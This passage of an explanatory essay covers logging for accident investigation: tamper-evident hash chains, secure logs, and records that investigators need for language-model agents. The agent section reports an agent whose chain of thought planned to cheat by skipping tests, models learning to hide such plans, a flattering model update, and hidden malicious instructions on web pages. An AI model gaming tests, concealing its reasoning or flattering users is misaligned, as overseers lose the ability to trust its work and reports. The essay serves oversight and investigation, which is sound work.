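This is closer to what a replay needs than the AI Act's list of events, but a plant would have to choose carefully where to connect the recorder. A recorder connected to the pump's level transmitter would have stored nothing after 03:00, while one connected to the network's input would have stored 40% every second. Neither record alone would reveal the fault, but an investigator with both could quickly see that the preparation code had been supplying the value.

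A recorder also cannot store a reason that the controller never represented separately. A robot that follows written rules can log which rule it applied. The pump's network could log that it proposed 78% and that the command was limited to 75%, but investigators would still need tests to find out why its parameters produced 78% from the inputs it received.

### Logs that reveal tampering

After an accident, the operator, the supplier or an intruder might want to change the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by including the hash of the previous entry in the calculation of each new one:

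h(n) = H( h(n−1), entry n )

Here H is the function that computes the hash. A simplified version with three-digit hashes shows how the chain works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the level and the command, and keep the last three digits. If the hash just before 03:30:00 was 100, the next three entries are:

| Time | Level used | Command | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:30:00 | 40 | 75 | 7 × 100 + 40 + 75 = 815 | 815 |
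| 03:30:01 | 40 | 75 | 7 × 815 + 40 + 75 = 5,820 | 820 |
| 03:30:02 | 40 | 75 | 7 × 820 + 40 + 75 = 5,855 | 855 |

Suppose someone changes the first level to 10 to hide the false reading. The first hash should now be 785, so the stored 815 no longer matches. If the forger replaces 815 with 785, the second hash must change to 610, the third to 385, and so on to the end of the log. But if the plant has already sent 855 to another organisation, the forger cannot change that copy, and it will no longer match the log.

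The simplified function is easy to cheat, because a level of 41 and a command of 74 also give 815. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash. Its hashes are 32 bytes long, so storing them for the pump would take another 2.8 MB a day.

A forger who controls the logging computer can rebuild the whole chain, so the protection depends on regularly sending hashes elsewhere. If the plant sends one every hour, someone could rewrite up to an hour of entries without detection. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to reduce this risk in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). The computer protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from that key and then deletes the old one. An intruder who takes over at 03:40 cannot recover the key used at 03:30, so they cannot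 convincingly forge the earlier entries.

A hash chain cannot restore deleted entries or show that a reading was true when the controller logged it, so the false level of 40% would have passed every check.

### Records for language-model agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers and deployers keep three kinds of information for investigating accidents that involve agents, and give them to investigators on request: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

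The list is based on three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as an unavailable tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting.

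Suppose an agent supervising the pump requests the level from the plant's database, and the database rejects the request because the agent has made too many. The connecting code supplies an old value of 40% without marking it as old, and the agent leaves the pump running. An investigator with only the activity log would see the value the agent received and might blame the agent's judgement. Information about the database would show the request limit, and documentation of the connecting code would show where the old value came from.

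Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, this text showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that models can learn to hide such plans if developers penalise them for writing the plans down, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

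Developers may struggle to find a cause even with full access. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. The company suspected that the problem came from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. To test an explanation like this, investigators need every intermediate version of the model and a record of what changed between versions.

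### Objections to detailed logging

The most obvious objection is cost. Storage is cheap for a controller like the pump's, but six months of compressed video from one camera takes about 10 TB, so a rule could allow plants to keep video for a shorter time. Staff time may cost more than storage, because someone has to check that the records still work after each software update. Plants can limit this work by replaying a few randomly chosen decisions every month.

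Suppliers may also object that logs and model files reveal trade secrets. A plant's measurements can likewise reveal how much it produces and how. Courts can protect such material under the liability directive, and the US process safety rule allows confidentiality agreements. A supplier could also deposit each model version with an independent organisation that releases it only after an accident, while the plant keeps the version's hash to verify the released copy. These measures give investigators access but do not help the public check the findings, as the redactions in Cruise's report showed.

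Extra logging can make a plant easier to attack. A log server connected to the controller gives an intruder another possible route in, and CISA warns that a central collection of plant data could help someone plan a more precise attack. The guidance recommends pushing data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems lasting access to it, and using one-way transfers to business networks. One option is a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command can travel back. The receiver cannot request a lost message again, but numbered entries would at least reveal the gap. Encryption can protect the stored copy, as long as the plant keeps the key where an accident or an intruder cannot destroy it.

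Engineers may worry most that logging will delay the controller, which could cause an accident if it has to wait for a slow disk before sending its command. The usual solution is to copy each entry into memory and let a separate process save it. The pump's entry is about 1.2 kilobytes, and copying it takes a tiny fraction of the one-second cycle. If the saving process falls behind, the controller should keep running and count the entries it drops. A crash could still destroy the entries waiting in memory, probably including those from the last moments before the failure, so it is safer to send entries to another computer immediately.

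This works less well for very fast controllers. One that made 10,000 decisions a second from 300 inputs would produce about 1 TB of data a day. It could keep a short stretch of data in memory and save it after a trigger, as fault recorders do, but the triggers would have to catch slow failures too.

Logging can also change the timing of the software it records. GE reproduced the alarm fault behind the 2003 blackout only after adding delays to the program, and logging could hide or expose a similar fault. Engineers should therefore test the controller with logging on and leave it on in service, so that the plant runs the version they tested.
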